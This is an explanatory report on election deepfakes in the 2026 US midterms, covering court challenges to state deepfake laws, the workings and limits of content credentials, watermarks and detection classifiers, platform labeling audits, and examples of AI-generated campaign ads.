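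Mendez blocked this law on August 5, 2025, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that prevents courts from treating a platform as the publisher of what its users post. He reasoned that deciding whether to take a post down is what publishers do, and that adding a label is much like editing, so the federal law overrode the state's.

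According to X Corp., California argues on appeal that the law doesn't treat platforms as publishers because it leaves them no editorial choice, that it doesn't make them monitor posts because users report the fakes, and that it punishes them for breaking a statute, not for publishing. X replies that someone still has to judge whether each video is deceptive, and that any state could get around Section 230 if "obey the law" counted as a separate duty. X's argument seems stronger, at least under the Ninth Circuit's earlier decisions. A California Senate committee had warned that a Section 230 challenge was likely.

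Some summaries misreport the ruling on AB 2655. *Deepfake laws around the world*, by Resemble AI, which sells deepfake detection, wrongly lists the First Amendment among the grounds for the ruling. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute says the court did not address AB 2655, but that is true only of its own client's claims. Mendez ruled for X and Rumble on that law. California then agreed with the other plaintiffs not to enforce it against any service that Section 230 protects, a group that includes nearly every platform.

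California filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit on January 12, 2026, and its opponents responded in March. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom (2026), two groups that support free speech online, filed a brief supporting the opponents. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. X's brief addresses only AB 2655 and Section 230, so the judges could decide the appeal without settling the free-speech question.

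Section 230 does not protect the person who makes a deepfake. It probably protects generative AI vendors less than it protects platforms, because it applies to information that someone else provides, and a vendor's model helps create the video. A state law requiring vendors to attach watermarks might therefore avoid the conflict with Section 230 that defeated AB 2655, but it would still have to satisfy the First Amendment.

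### Minnesota and Hawaii

Kohls also sued in Minnesota, together with Mary Franson, a state legislator who had reposted Musk's copy of the Harris video. On February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit refused to block Minnesota's law while the case continued, but it did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

Colloton held that Kohls had no standing to sue because his videos were labeled as parody, so no reasonable person would take them as fact and the law did not cover them. Franson did have standing because she had shared the video without a label. A sitting governor and a sitting US senator had apparently believed it was realistic. But she had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction against a law she had voted for.

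Under the decision, the same video is lawful when Kohls posts it and arguably a crime when someone reposts it without his label. In a March petition asking the full court to rehear the case, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the word "parody" was in the video's title, not in the video, and that the statute makes no exception for labels. The institute's reading of the text is persuasive, though the panel's reading would punish fewer people.

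X's separate challenge to the Minnesota law has also been unsuccessful so far. The judge paused X's constitutional claims while Kohls's appeal was pending, according to Internet Cases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). In December 2025, she rejected X's early request for judgment because X had not shown that the law was likely to harm it, according to Law360's *X Corp. v. Ellison*. The law seems to have remained in force through the midterms.

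Hawaii lost more clearly on January 30, 2026, when Judge Shanlyn Park struck down Act 191 in another suit by the Babylon Bee. The law covered ads distributed "in reckless disregard of the risk" of harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Changing how people vote is the purpose of nearly every political ad, so that condition excluded very little. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, called the decision an important victory for satire.

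### The case for these laws

Supporters argue that the usual remedies are too slow. A libel suit can take years, and no court will rerun an election because a candidate later wins damages. Public Citizen warns that someone could release a deepfake hours before the vote, too late for anyone to debunk it. California's expert witness told Mendez that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counter. Although more speech is a good answer to a bad argument, a voter who has watched a deepfake of a candidate confessing to something may never see the correction.

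They also argue that a deepfake is closer to forgery than to opinion. Under a law against faking Harris's voice, anyone who thinks she was unqualified can still say so or hire an impressionist, but can't pretend that she said it herself. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (2025), which backed California in court, compared AB 2839 to laws against impersonating officials and using someone's likeness without permission, though it conceded that AB 2839 went further. A labeling law interferes even less, because the ad still runs and viewers learn that it is fake. If labeling is voluntary and only the most scrupulous campaigns do it, the others gain an advantage by deceiving people.

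### The free-speech case against them

Opponents point out that the First Amendment protects many lies. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military honors, partly because a government with the power to punish falsehood could use it against critics. That danger is greatest for campaign speech, because the officials who write and enforce the rules are often candidates themselves. The opponents' best example is Newsom, a Democratic governor, who announced that he had outlawed a parody video of Harris, his party's presidential nominee.

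They also doubt that anyone can reliably tell which posts a law like AB 2655 covers. X Corp. gave the example of a real clip of JD Vance, posted by Harris's campaign, that ended just before the words that reversed his meaning. That clip may have misled more people than an obvious AI cartoon would, yet it was unclear whether AB 2655 covered it. Platforms would have had to make such decisions about at least 866 candidates, and one service carried 942 million posts over two days around the 2024 election. Because platforms could be sued for leaving a post up but not for taking one down, the safe choice was to remove anything doubtful. Satirists and small accounts, which can't afford lawyers, would lose the most.

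The two sides disagree less about some narrower laws. Mendez suggested that California could target false statements about when, where or how to vote, or allow lawsuits only from candidates whom a fake had actually harmed. A law limited to voting procedures might have covered the New Hampshire robocalls, but it would not cover fake speeches or scandals, which most of the 2026 deepfakes contained.

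Several of Warner's requests resemble the alternatives on Mendez's list, such as fact-checking and public education. States would find it harder to prove that a ban was necessary if platforms adopted those measures and they worked, but would have better evidence for the next law if the measures failed or companies ignored them.

### Could federal law override the states?

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed a 10-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, with no exemption for election rules. The version that passed the House exempted laws with criminal penalties, so Minnesota's ban would probably have survived, but states with purely civil disclosure rules might have been unable to enforce them. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

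Trump tried another route in December 2025, with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. It also called for a federal law that would override them but leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states. Elections were not among the subjects listed. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and this one was aimed mainly at rules for AI developers. Most election deepfake laws regulate the people who make or distribute the ads, so they may not be early targets.

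Congress had not passed a general override of state laws by early December 2026. Public Citizen wants Congress to protect the states' authority, arguing that the federal government has failed to act on political deepfakes. Morelle's disclosure bill is less hostile to the states but will raise the same issue, because Congress would have to decide whether a national label replaces stricter state rules or only sets a minimum.

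## Can content credentials, watermarks and detectors do what the letters ask?

These tools can do only part of what the letters ask. Content credentials and watermarks can identify AI media very reliably, but only if the toolmaker adds them and they are still there when someone checks. Even then, platforms often show no label. In September 2026, researchers uploaded 17 AI-made files, most with machine-readable marks, to four large platforms, which labeled 61 percent of the uploads. Classifiers don't need marks, but they make too many mistakes for a platform to rely on them alone. If one uploaded video in a hundred is AI-made, a classifier that is right 95 percent of the time will flag about five genuine videos for every AI video it catches.

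### How content credentials work

Suppose a campaign worker uses an AI image generator that follows the C2PA standard to make a picture of her candidate touring a factory.

1. The generator writes a record of the image, including which program made it and that AI was involved. C2PA calls this record a manifest.
2. It calculates a hash, a short code derived from the image file, and puts that in the manifest too. Almost any change to the file would produce a different hash, so the manifest fits only this version.
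3. It signs the manifest with a secret key that only the company holds. A certificate from an outside authority shows whose key it is.
4. The worker brightens the sky in an editing program that also supports C2PA. The program adds a record of the edit, a new hash and its own signature.
5. She uploads the picture to a social network, which checks that the signer is on a list of trusted signers, calculates the hash again and compares it with the one in the manifest. If everything matches, the network knows who signed the record and that nobody has changed the picture since.

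A valid signature does not prove that a picture is truthful, because a camera can sign a real photograph of a staged event. In *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a report by a Microsoft team, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) point out that viewers still have to decide whether to trust the signer.

Credentials are also easy to lose. If the worker opens her picture in an app that does not support C2PA and saves it again, the app may drop the manifest. If the app keeps it, the hash no longer matches and the check fails, even though she may only have made the file smaller. A screenshot is a new file with no manifest. Most platforms compress uploads and usually remove the manifest in the process. A platform can read the credentials first and add its own label, but if someone downloads the picture and posts it elsewhere, that copy has no credentials.

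*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a manifest as evidence when present and "silent when absent", and recommends using credentials alongside watermarks and other safeguards. A manifest could be missing because someone removed it, because the picture came from an AI tool that never added one, or because it came from an ordinary phone. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people will keep removing credentials unless platforms treat unsigned media as suspicious. But treating it that way would be unfair until nearly all genuine media is signed, and the first consumer camera with C2PA built in, a Leica, came out only in October 2023.

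### Can someone fake the credentials?

Content credentials, watermarks and detectors can sometimes do what the letters ask. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) examined the C2PA specifications and several programs that check credentials. It concluded that the standard did not meet its own security goals and was not ready for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence.

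In one example, a photographer used a Nikon camera to sign an AI-made image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, so everyone should have known not to trust the signature. Months later, one checking program still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, but neither showed that Nikon had revoked the certificate. C2PA makes checking for revoked certificates optional, partly to protect users' privacy.

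The researchers also changed the location recorded in a photo from a Google Pixel 10 Pro without invalidating the signature. C2PA lets a device leave some data, such as location, outside the protected part of a file so that people can delete it later. That is useful for a photographer at a protest, but it also lets a forger change the recorded location to another city.

The example closest to Warner's requests comes from Arizona, where the secretary of state's office ran a pilot program for signing its media. One of its images passed the checks in January 2025 but failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. By comparison, federal law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. Warner asked platforms to help election officials use credentials for their public communications, but officials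 who use them may find that an old, genuine post no longer passes the checks.

These flaws matter more for proving that real footage is real than for labeling AI media. Someone who wants to pass off a deepfake as real has little reason to forge a signature when most genuine videos have none. Golaszewski and colleagues say the January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of their suggestions, although the April version addressed none of their remaining concerns.

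### How an invisible watermark works

A watermark can survive some of the changes that destroy credentials because it is in the picture itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's version for images, which uses two neural networks, or programs that learn from examples. The encoder adds a pattern to a finished image by changing its pixels very slightly. The decoder scores how strongly that pattern seems to be present in an image. Google trained the system on images that it had cropped, compressed, recolored or otherwise altered, so that the decoder would learn to recognize the pattern after ordinary editing.

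The pattern can also carry a short message. In the version Google offers to partners, the message is 136 bits long, enough to identify the model or customer that made the image. A stronger pattern would survive more editing and could carry a longer message, but it would be easier to see. Simple logos and nearly blank images are especially hard to mark invisibly.

Google has to choose a score above which the decoder reports a watermark. A low threshold causes more false alarms, in which the decoder reports a watermark in an image that has none. A platform might then put an AI label on a genuine photograph of a candidate, giving her an excuse to dismiss it. Raising the threshold leads to more misses, in which the decoder fails to detect a real watermark and the platform treats the image as unmarked.

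Gowal and colleagues tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs, using 30 kinds of everyday alteration. They set the threshold so that about one in 1,000 unmarked images would cause a false alarm, even after severe alterations. The decoder found 99.98 percent of the watermarks on average, while the best of seven rival systems found about 91 percent. When they combined several alterations at their most extreme, the decoder still found 98 percent.

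Those are excellent results, though Google was testing its own product, and on still images rather than video. The tests covered ordinary changes, not deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried instead to make attacks difficult and expensive. Young and colleagues cite recent research in which attackers removed nearly all of the watermarks with little loss of quality. Bernard notes that OpenAI, which uses SynthID, warns in the FAQ for its checking tool that people can strip the signals.

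An image without a SynthID watermark may still be AI-generated, because the company whose tool made it may use a different watermarking system or none. To do what Warner asked, a platform would need a decoder for each major system and would have to run them on a huge number of uploads. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to run far more often than encoders, so platforms rather than vendors would do much of the computing.

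#### Using both together

Companies can link watermarks to content credentials. The watermark carries a reference number, and the vendor keeps a copy of the manifest in a database under that number. If a platform removes the credentials, anyone with the decoder can still look them up.

Young and colleagues recommend this combination, but would show the result to the public only if the file has a valid manifest attached, or if the watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. Compression alone changes the hash. So for a typical video on social media, the watermark may show which tool made it, but the stored record can't confirm that nobody has edited it since.

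Visible watermarks are much weaker. Young and colleagues say that even beginners can remove them and that people can add fake ones to genuine media. Visible marks mainly help honest users disclose what they did.

### Do platforms label marked media?

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label media made with well-known AI tools. Over three weeks in 2025, it published 516 test posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labeled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Google and Meta often failed to label media from their own AI tools.

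Indicator published a second audit on March 18, 2026, two days after Warner sent his letters. It posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. Some of the failures began with the companies that make the tools. Meta did not seem to attach content credentials to media from its meta.ai site, even though it helps govern C2PA. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labeled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry.

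The third audit took place on September 21, six weeks before the election. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) used ten AI tools to make realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted the 17 files from an empty account and checked for labels after 24 hours. Not every platform accepted every file, so there were 59 uploads, and 36 of them got a label.

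| Platform | Labeled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labeled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | Not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | Not tested |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The two columns are not directly comparable, because the researchers used different tools and the September samples were tiny. Instagram probably improved, but perhaps by less than the table suggests. Rijsbosch and colleagues work in the Netherlands and Switzerland, and new European rules on marking AI media took effect in August, so Americans may have seen fewer labels.

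Results depended heavily on which generator made the media. All seven uploads from Google's Gemini got a label, but only one of seven from Kling AI, a Chinese generator, did. TikTok missed both OpenAI files, although both carried content credentials, which TikTok says it reads. YouTube missed the OpenAI video, though it had labeled everything from OpenAI in March. It labeled a video from the generator Luma in which the researchers had found no machine-readable mark, possibly because it had introduced its own detection system in May.

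The researchers then downloaded what they could and looked for the original marks. Most of the metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognize the companies' own media. Only TikTok consistently attached new credentials that other platforms could read to the files it had labeled. Warner asked platforms to screen for credentials but did not ask them to preserve the ones they found, which would have helped people trace a fake from one site to another.

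These audits were fairly easy tests, because nobody had tried to hide where the files came from. Rijsbosch and colleagues also examined real posts found with search terms such as "war" and "trump". Among 400 of these posts, they identified 43 realistic fakes of people, places or events. Only 14 of the 43, or 33 percent, carried an AI label. The sample is small, and the researchers may have missed the most convincing fakes, but the result suggests that platforms label the media people actually post less reliably than clean test files.

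Even a correct label may be hard to find. In the researchers' larger collection of 10,722 posts, 40 percent of Instagram's AI labels and 18 percent of YouTube's appeared only in the post's description, which takes a click or two to open.

### How classifiers work, and why they get worse

A classifier learns from examples too. Its developers show it thousands or millions of images or videos, each labeled "real" or "AI-made". The program adjusts itself until it can separate the two groups, perhaps by picking up on textures or movements that people would not notice. It then gives each new video a score and flags the video if the score is above a threshold the developers chose.

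A detector learns to recognize the traces left by the generators that made the fakes in its training data, and a newer generator may not leave the same traces. The detector may also learn an irrelevant difference, such as the real examples being more heavily compressed than the fakes.

Researchers often measure classifiers by AUC ("area under the curve"), the chance that a classifier gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen real item. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 100 percent, and guessing gives 50 percent. AUC differs from the share of answers that are right because it does not depend on the threshold, the score at which an item is labeled fake.

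*Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025) shows how quickly a classifier's performance can decline. One classifier had an AUC of 99.7 percent on fakes from the version of a dataset it had trained on, but 90.2 percent on the next version, which had newer kinds of deepfake. The versions differ by only months of progress in deepfakes. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) notes that performance can fall sharply when generators adopt a fundamentally different design, so it recommends training detectors on older generators and testing them on newer ones.

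Studies also find that detectors do worse on media that has circulated online than in the laboratory. Social networks compress and shrink files, and users crop them or add captions. Pirogov and Artemev (2025), in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild*, imitated some of these conditions with more than 500,000 deepfake images. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested had an AUC above 60 percent, and ordinary image compression could significantly worsen the results.

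Another benchmark, Deepfake-Eval-2024, uses deepfakes shared on social media in 2024. The best commercial detector was right 82 percent of the time, while three open-source models retrained for the purpose scored between 61 and 69 percent. But in *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) raised one of those open-source methods to 81 percent just by choosing better settings. Some poor scores may therefore reflect how researchers set up a detector rather than what it can do.

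#### Political deepfakes

Two studies tested detectors on political material. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 232 images and 173 videos, mostly American, that had circulated since 2018 and that journalists or fact-checkers had verified as real or fake. The best detectors from universities and government reached an AUC of about 75 percent on images and 74 percent on videos. Paid tools generally did better, possibly because their makers keep updating them, but every detector had trouble.

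The second study, *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026), is newer and larger. It compared 10,800 AI-generated clips of invented politicians giving speeches, holding rallies and so on with 2,632 real clips from sources such as the White House and the Senate. *CivicBench* tested published detectors that had been trained on other AI videos. Their AUCs ranged from 45 to 78 percent, so the worst detector did slightly worse than guessing.

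The false alarms may be more worrying. The researchers had set each detector to flag 5 percent of the real videos in its training data, but the detectors flagged between 10.6 and 15.1 percent of real political footage. Cakiroglu and colleagues also built their own detector, which reached an AUC of 94 percent and wrongly flagged 8 percent of the real clips. That is a big improvement, although the same team designed both the detector and the test.

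Young and colleagues are more optimistic about private detectors. They estimate that Microsoft's could be right about 95 percent of the time, but only for generators it already covers and when nobody is trying to fool it. This makes Warner's request that vendors share a classifier when they release a new model look especially sensible. A vendor knows its own generator better than anyone else, and platforms would not have to wait for examples to circulate.

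Fake audio is even harder to detect, according to Young and colleagues, because voices, languages, accents and recording quality vary so much. A robocall like the fake Biden message of 2024 also has no picture to examine.

### How many flagged videos would be genuine?

Suppose people upload 100,000 videos to a platform, of which 1,000 are AI-made and 99,000 are genuine. The platform checks them all with a classifier that catches 95 percent of AI videos and wrongly flags 5 percent of genuine ones.

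The classifier flags 950 of the AI videos. It also flags 5 percent of the 99,000 genuine videos, which is 4,950. Of the 5,900 flagged videos, 84 percent are genuine. In general, if *p* is the share of uploads that are AI-made, *t* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false alarm rate, then:

Genuine share of flagged videos = *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *tp*]

The table repeats the calculation with other error rates. The second row uses the lowest false alarm rate among the published detectors that Cakiroglu and colleagues tested. The last two rows use the average rates from Google's SynthID test, on the assumption that video watermarks work as well as image watermarks.

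| Check | AI videos caught | AI videos missed | Genuine videos flagged | Genuine share of flagged videos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, 5% false alarms | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 84% |
| Classifier, 10.6% false alarms | 950 | 50 | 10,494 | 92% |
| Watermark, on every AI video | 1,000 | 0 | 99 | 9% |
| Watermark, on half of the AI videos | 500 | 500 | 99 | 17% |

A classifier that catches 95 percent of AI videos would need a false alarm rate below about 1 percent for most of the videos it flags to be AI-made. The platform could lower the false alarm rate by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier would then miss more AI videos. Most AI videos are not deceptive deepfakes of politicians, so even a correct flag is only a reason for a moderator to review the video.

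The same classifier is much more useful to a journalist checking suspicious clips. If half of the clips she sends to a vendor are AI-made, only 5 percent of the clips it flags will be genuine. That is a good argument for Warner's "rapid-response" channels. It is also a good argument for using classifiers on videos that users have reported or that are spreading unusually fast, rather than automatically labeling everything the classifiers flag.

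YouTube already treats a classifier's result as weaker evidence than a mark. Creators can remove a label that YouTube's internal system added, but not one based on more reliable signals.

### Requests that conflict

Warner asked platforms to consider open-sourcing their detection tools, but Young and colleagues recommend letting only trusted partners use a detector, limiting how often each partner can query it, and hiding its exact scores. In Microsoft's experiments, attackers who could not see inside a detector fooled it 41 percent of the time, and extra training reduced this to 2 percent.

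Keeping detectors private may also shut out small newsrooms and local election officials, if they don't qualify as trusted partners. Secrecy helps only if the detectors work well. In August 2026 Indicator looked for detectors from 13 companies, found six and fooled five of them.

Watermarks present a similar problem. Gowal and colleagues say they become particularly easy to remove if a company publishes its encoder or decoder. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) deals with the same trade-off. Content credentials largely avoid it, because the public key that checks a signature can't be used to create one. Platforms could also open-source tools that track copies of known fakes, which would reveal less about how the platforms detect new ones.

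Such tracking tools usually rely on fingerprints, codes that stay roughly the same when someone crops or compresses a file. A platform could use these fingerprints to match uploads against the public database that Warner requested. But two different images can have similar fingerprints, so Young and colleagues advise having a person review the matches. This review would take time and money in the last days of a campaign, when speed matters most.

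Labeling everything also conflicts with keeping labels informative. Warner wanted marks on "any media" from a company's AI or editing tools. If a news photographer uses an AI tool to remove a speck of dust, the credentials will correctly record that AI changed the picture. A platform that reduces this record to "made with AI" makes a real photograph look fake, and the politician in it can take advantage of that. Young and colleagues suggest showing viewers which part of the picture changed, and the original if possible. This is more accurate than a simple label but harder to fit into a social media feed.

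### Models that add no marks

The biggest gap is media from tools that add no marks or whose users can turn them off, as with open models such as Stable Diffusion. Some open models can run on a single consumer graphics card.

Cakiroglu and colleagues chose eight such video generators for their benchmark because the clips carry no marks, which they think makes the tools more attractive to attackers. The generators came from seven developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and NVIDIA, none of which received a letter from Warner. His request about resellers doesn't cover people who use an open model at home, because they aren't reselling anything.

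Because these videos carry no marks, platforms depend most on classifiers for the people who are trying hardest to deceive them.

Young and colleagues describe a California law that, from January 2027, will forbid websites that distribute the models from knowingly offering a generator that does not add lasting marks to its output. Large platforms will also have to look for provenance data and keep it where that is technically feasible. The law will take effect too late for the midterms, and it can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.

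## Which AI-generated ads did campaigns run before the midterms?

Campaigns, parties and outside groups used AI to make material ranging from cheap background shots to speeches their opponents never gave. The NRSC made videos of Chuck Schumer and James Talarico saying remarks of theirs that had existed only as text. Others invented the words too. Brian Shortsleeve, a Republican running for governor of Massachusetts, used a copy of Governor Maura Healey's voice to deliver made-up lines. A group opposed to Representative Thomas Massie showed him checking into a hotel with two Democratic congresswomen. Deck (2026) reports in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that the makers, mostly Republican, spent that amount promoting AI ads.

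When critics objected, the ads' makers usually answered that the words were real, the ad was satire, or it carried a label. These defenses are stronger for some ads than for others.

### AI in place of a film crew

The least troubling ads used AI in place of stock footage or hired actors. *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (Axios, 2026) gives two examples. Harry Dunn, a Democrat running for the House in Maryland, included a brief shot of men in suits marked "Crypto" and "AIPAC", a pro-Israel lobbying group, throwing golden basketballs at a carnival stall. The men represent interest groups, and nobody would mistake them for real people. Andrew Cuomo, a former Democratic governor who ran for mayor of New York City as an independent, faked only himself, appearing as a subway conductor, a stockbroker and a window washer.

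Jasmine Crockett, who lost the Texas Democratic Senate primary to Talarico, ended one ad with a shot of herself standing with a huge crowd. Axios wrote that she had used AI to inflate the crowd, although another Axios report says only that she was accused of doing so. Her campaign would not answer directly when Texas reporters asked, according to Dale. If the crowd was fake, the background shot was misleading, because voters were likely to treat it as evidence of her support and had no easy way to notice the fakery.

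Jesse Jackson Jr., a Democrat who ran for the House in Illinois, used AI in an ad to restore the voice of Bobby Rush, a former congressman who was endorsing him. Throat cancer had damaged Rush's voice. Rush starts the ad in his own weak voice, explains that he asked the producers to use AI, and continues in the restored one. *Artificial Intelligence Is Taking Over Political Campaigns* (Caldwell, 2026) quotes his explanation: "Cancer damaged my vocal cords, but it didn't take away my voice."

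### Obvious satire

The Republican Senate primary in Texas produced several AI cartoons and spoofs. In mid-January 2026 Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general, posted a video of Senator John Cornyn dancing with Crockett. The narrator says, "Publicly, they're opponents. Privately, they're perfectly in step." Paxton wrote that Cornyn had called Crockett his "dance partner". The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Crockett's campaign replied that the ad attacked bipartisanship rather than anything of substance.

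Cornyn's campaign responded with "Love Shack", a music video set to a parody of the B-52s' 1989 song. An AI likeness of Paxton drives a convertible with two women. Black squares with the words "Mistress #1" and "Mistress #2" cover their faces. Fox 26 Houston's *Cornyn campaign targets Paxton with AI-generated 'Love Shack' parody ad* reports that the campaign called the video a reminder of Paxton's scandals, which it said included two affairs and the use of an alias, "Dave P.", for Uber rides. Neither Reuters nor Caldwell mentions an AI label on the video, and Paxton's campaign did not respond to either of them. The B-52s said they endorsed neither candidate and had demanded that the campaign stop using their song.

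Satire is a good defense of the pictures in "Love Shack", since nobody would mistake a music video with captioned mistresses for footage of a real drive. But Cornyn's campaign meant the allegations behind the pictures to be taken as fact, and voters had to judge them like the claims in any other attack ad.

Other campaigns made similar jokes. Paxton's ad showed an AI-generated Cornyn going down a water slide, to criticize him for leaving Washington for spring break. In Georgia's race for governor, Brad Raffensperger's ad showed his Republican rivals firing guns into the air, and Burt Jones's showed Rick Jackson shoveling money into a furnace. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, ended an ad with a scene of himself beating Trump in a fistfight, The Daily Signal reported.

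Scott Babwah Brennen, who studies AI in politics, told Michigan Public (2026) that AI parodies continue a centuries-old tradition of political satire, but he thinks their scale, speed and perhaps realism are new.

#### A joke with a false claim in it

In June, Citizens for Sanity, a conservative nonprofit group, posted six AI ads mocking Talarico over several days. In one, he wears a dress like Julie Andrews's in *The Sound of Music* and sings a version of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. The group ran the ads on X and on Facebook, where they appeared on screens about 1.4 million times, according to *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026).

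People may well believe the lyrics, which have Talarico enjoying "changing the gender of all your offspring", though few will believe that he put on the dress. Tuquero found that the lyrics misrepresent Talarico's position, because he had said that month that he opposed gender reassignment surgery for minors. Another of the ads shows him rolling out a welcome mat at the border for men with tattoos and guns. Talarico had said that the border should have a giant welcome mat "and a lock on the door", but the group left out the lock.

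An obviously fake ad can still misinform people, and labeling its pictures as AI would not correct its policy claims. Talarico's spokesperson, JT Ennis, accused Paxton and Washington interests of distorting Talarico's likeness because they could not win on the facts. Citizens for Sanity did not answer Tuquero's questions.

Talarico's opponents also shared AI images outside of ads. On June 9 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, posted an image of what looked like a female version of Talarico. Google's Gemini identified most or all of the picture as generated or edited with Google's AI, presumably by detecting Google's watermark. The check worked as Warner had hoped, but people would see the result only if they thought to run it.

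### Real text, fake video

The NRSC's best-known deepfakes showed an AI copy of a Democrat speaking his own written words, because text alone makes dull video.

#### Schumer

On October 17, 2025, in the third week of a government shutdown, the NRSC posted a 30-second video on X and YouTube. In it, an AI-generated Schumer says "Every day gets better for us" and grins. A narrator accuses him of treating people's livelihoods as a game, then asks, "Really Chuck, how's that?" The video then shows news clips about military families waiting in line and control towers closing.

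Schumer had said those words to the news site Punchbowl News, which published them only as text. He was talking about his party's position in the dispute, and went on to explain that Democrats had prepared for the fight, had known health care would be at the center of it, and had not given in as Republicans expected. The NRSC removed that explanation and replaced it with a crueler one.

Joanna Rodriguez, the NRSC's communications director, told NPR for *A GOP attack ad deepfakes Chuck Schumer with AI* (2025), "These are Chuck Schumer's own words." Schumer did say the sentence, but the NRSC had no recording to show how he said it, and it invented the grin. Hany Farid, the forensics specialist, pointed out that the committee could have put the quote over a photograph, as campaigns often do. That version could have been just as misleading about the context, but it would not have falsely shown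 him gloating. Schumer's office did not respond to NPR.

#### Talarico

The NRSC's March ad about Talarico was longer. A narrator introduces it as a "dramatic reading", and for most of the ad, an AI-generated Talarico in a blazer stands in front of a Texas flag and reads his old posts to the camera. According to The Bulwark's *How to Counter the GOP's AI Psyops*, the posts appear on screen over his mouth, a deep, echoing voice repeats words such as "white men", and a scream familiar from internet memes follows the last post.

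Talarico himself wrote the posts in 2021, except the one about Planned Parenthood, which dates from 2013. The NRSC published a transcript, which makes it fairly easy to tell his posts from the remarks the NRSC added.

| Subject of the post | What Talarico wrote | What the NRSC had him add |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | "Radicalized white men are the greatest domestic terrorist threat in our country" | "Oh I remember this one" and "So true, so true" |
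| Pronouns | His office was the first in the Texas Capitol's history to put pronouns on its business cards | "Oh I love this one too!" |
| Religion | Christians had used scripture to justify bullying transgender children, but in his faith "God is non-binary" | "Oh this one is touching" |
| His upbringing | As a white man he could have been radicalized too, but he had learned about equality and inclusion when young | "Should have been a preacher" |
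| Planned Parenthood | He had been the only teenage boy at its 2004 march | "Oh and best for last!" |

Dale found no evidence that Talarico had ever made the self-praising comments. Though short, they change the ad's message. A post from 2021 shows what he thought at the time, but adding "So true, so true" makes him appear to endorse it again, with pleasure, as a Senate candidate.

A source familiar with the NRSC's thinking defended the ad to Dale by saying that "all we have done is visualize" Talarico's real words. That is false because the ad also contains the added lines, and the source had no comment on them. Rodriguez said Democrats were panicking over "James Talarico's own words", which did not address them either. The committee's press release also accused Talarico of "advocating for open borders", a subject that none of the posts in the ad mentions.

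His campaign did not dispute the posts, which was probably wise, since arguing over which lines were fake would have drawn attention to the real ones. Ennis first said that Republicans were making "stale attacks", according to the Washington Examiner, and later accused them of making deepfakes to mislead Texans.

#### The missing senator

It is unclear which sitting senator appeared in the other NRSC video that Warner's office mentioned. In late March, Reuters counted three recent deepfake ads by national Republicans but described only the one depicting Talarico.

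Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia is a reasonable guess, because the NRSC used AI clips in at least two other ads against him. Or Warner's office may have misdated the Schumer video. Cornyn's "Love Shack" came out that month too, but it showed Paxton, who was not a senator, and Cornyn's own campaign made it.

#### Platner

In April the NRSC targeted Graham Platner, a Democratic Senate candidate in Maine, with a video. It shows an AI-generated Platner typing shirtless, hunched over a laptop, while a voice much like his reads old comments from online forums. His campaign did not immediately respond to The Daily Signal.

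The Platner ad is somewhat closer to what happened than the Talarico ad, since Platner did type his comments. But the NRSC chose how he looked while typing them, in a way that would make him seem unpleasant.

### Invented speech and acts

Shortsleeve's campaign released a radio ad in which an AI-generated version of Healey's voice says things she never said, including remarks about the Massachusetts economy. Biometric Update reported neither a disclosure nor a reply from Healey. Radio suits this kind of fake because listeners have only the voice to judge by and can't spot odd mouth movements. Any disclosure also has to be spoken, so someone who tunes in late may miss it.

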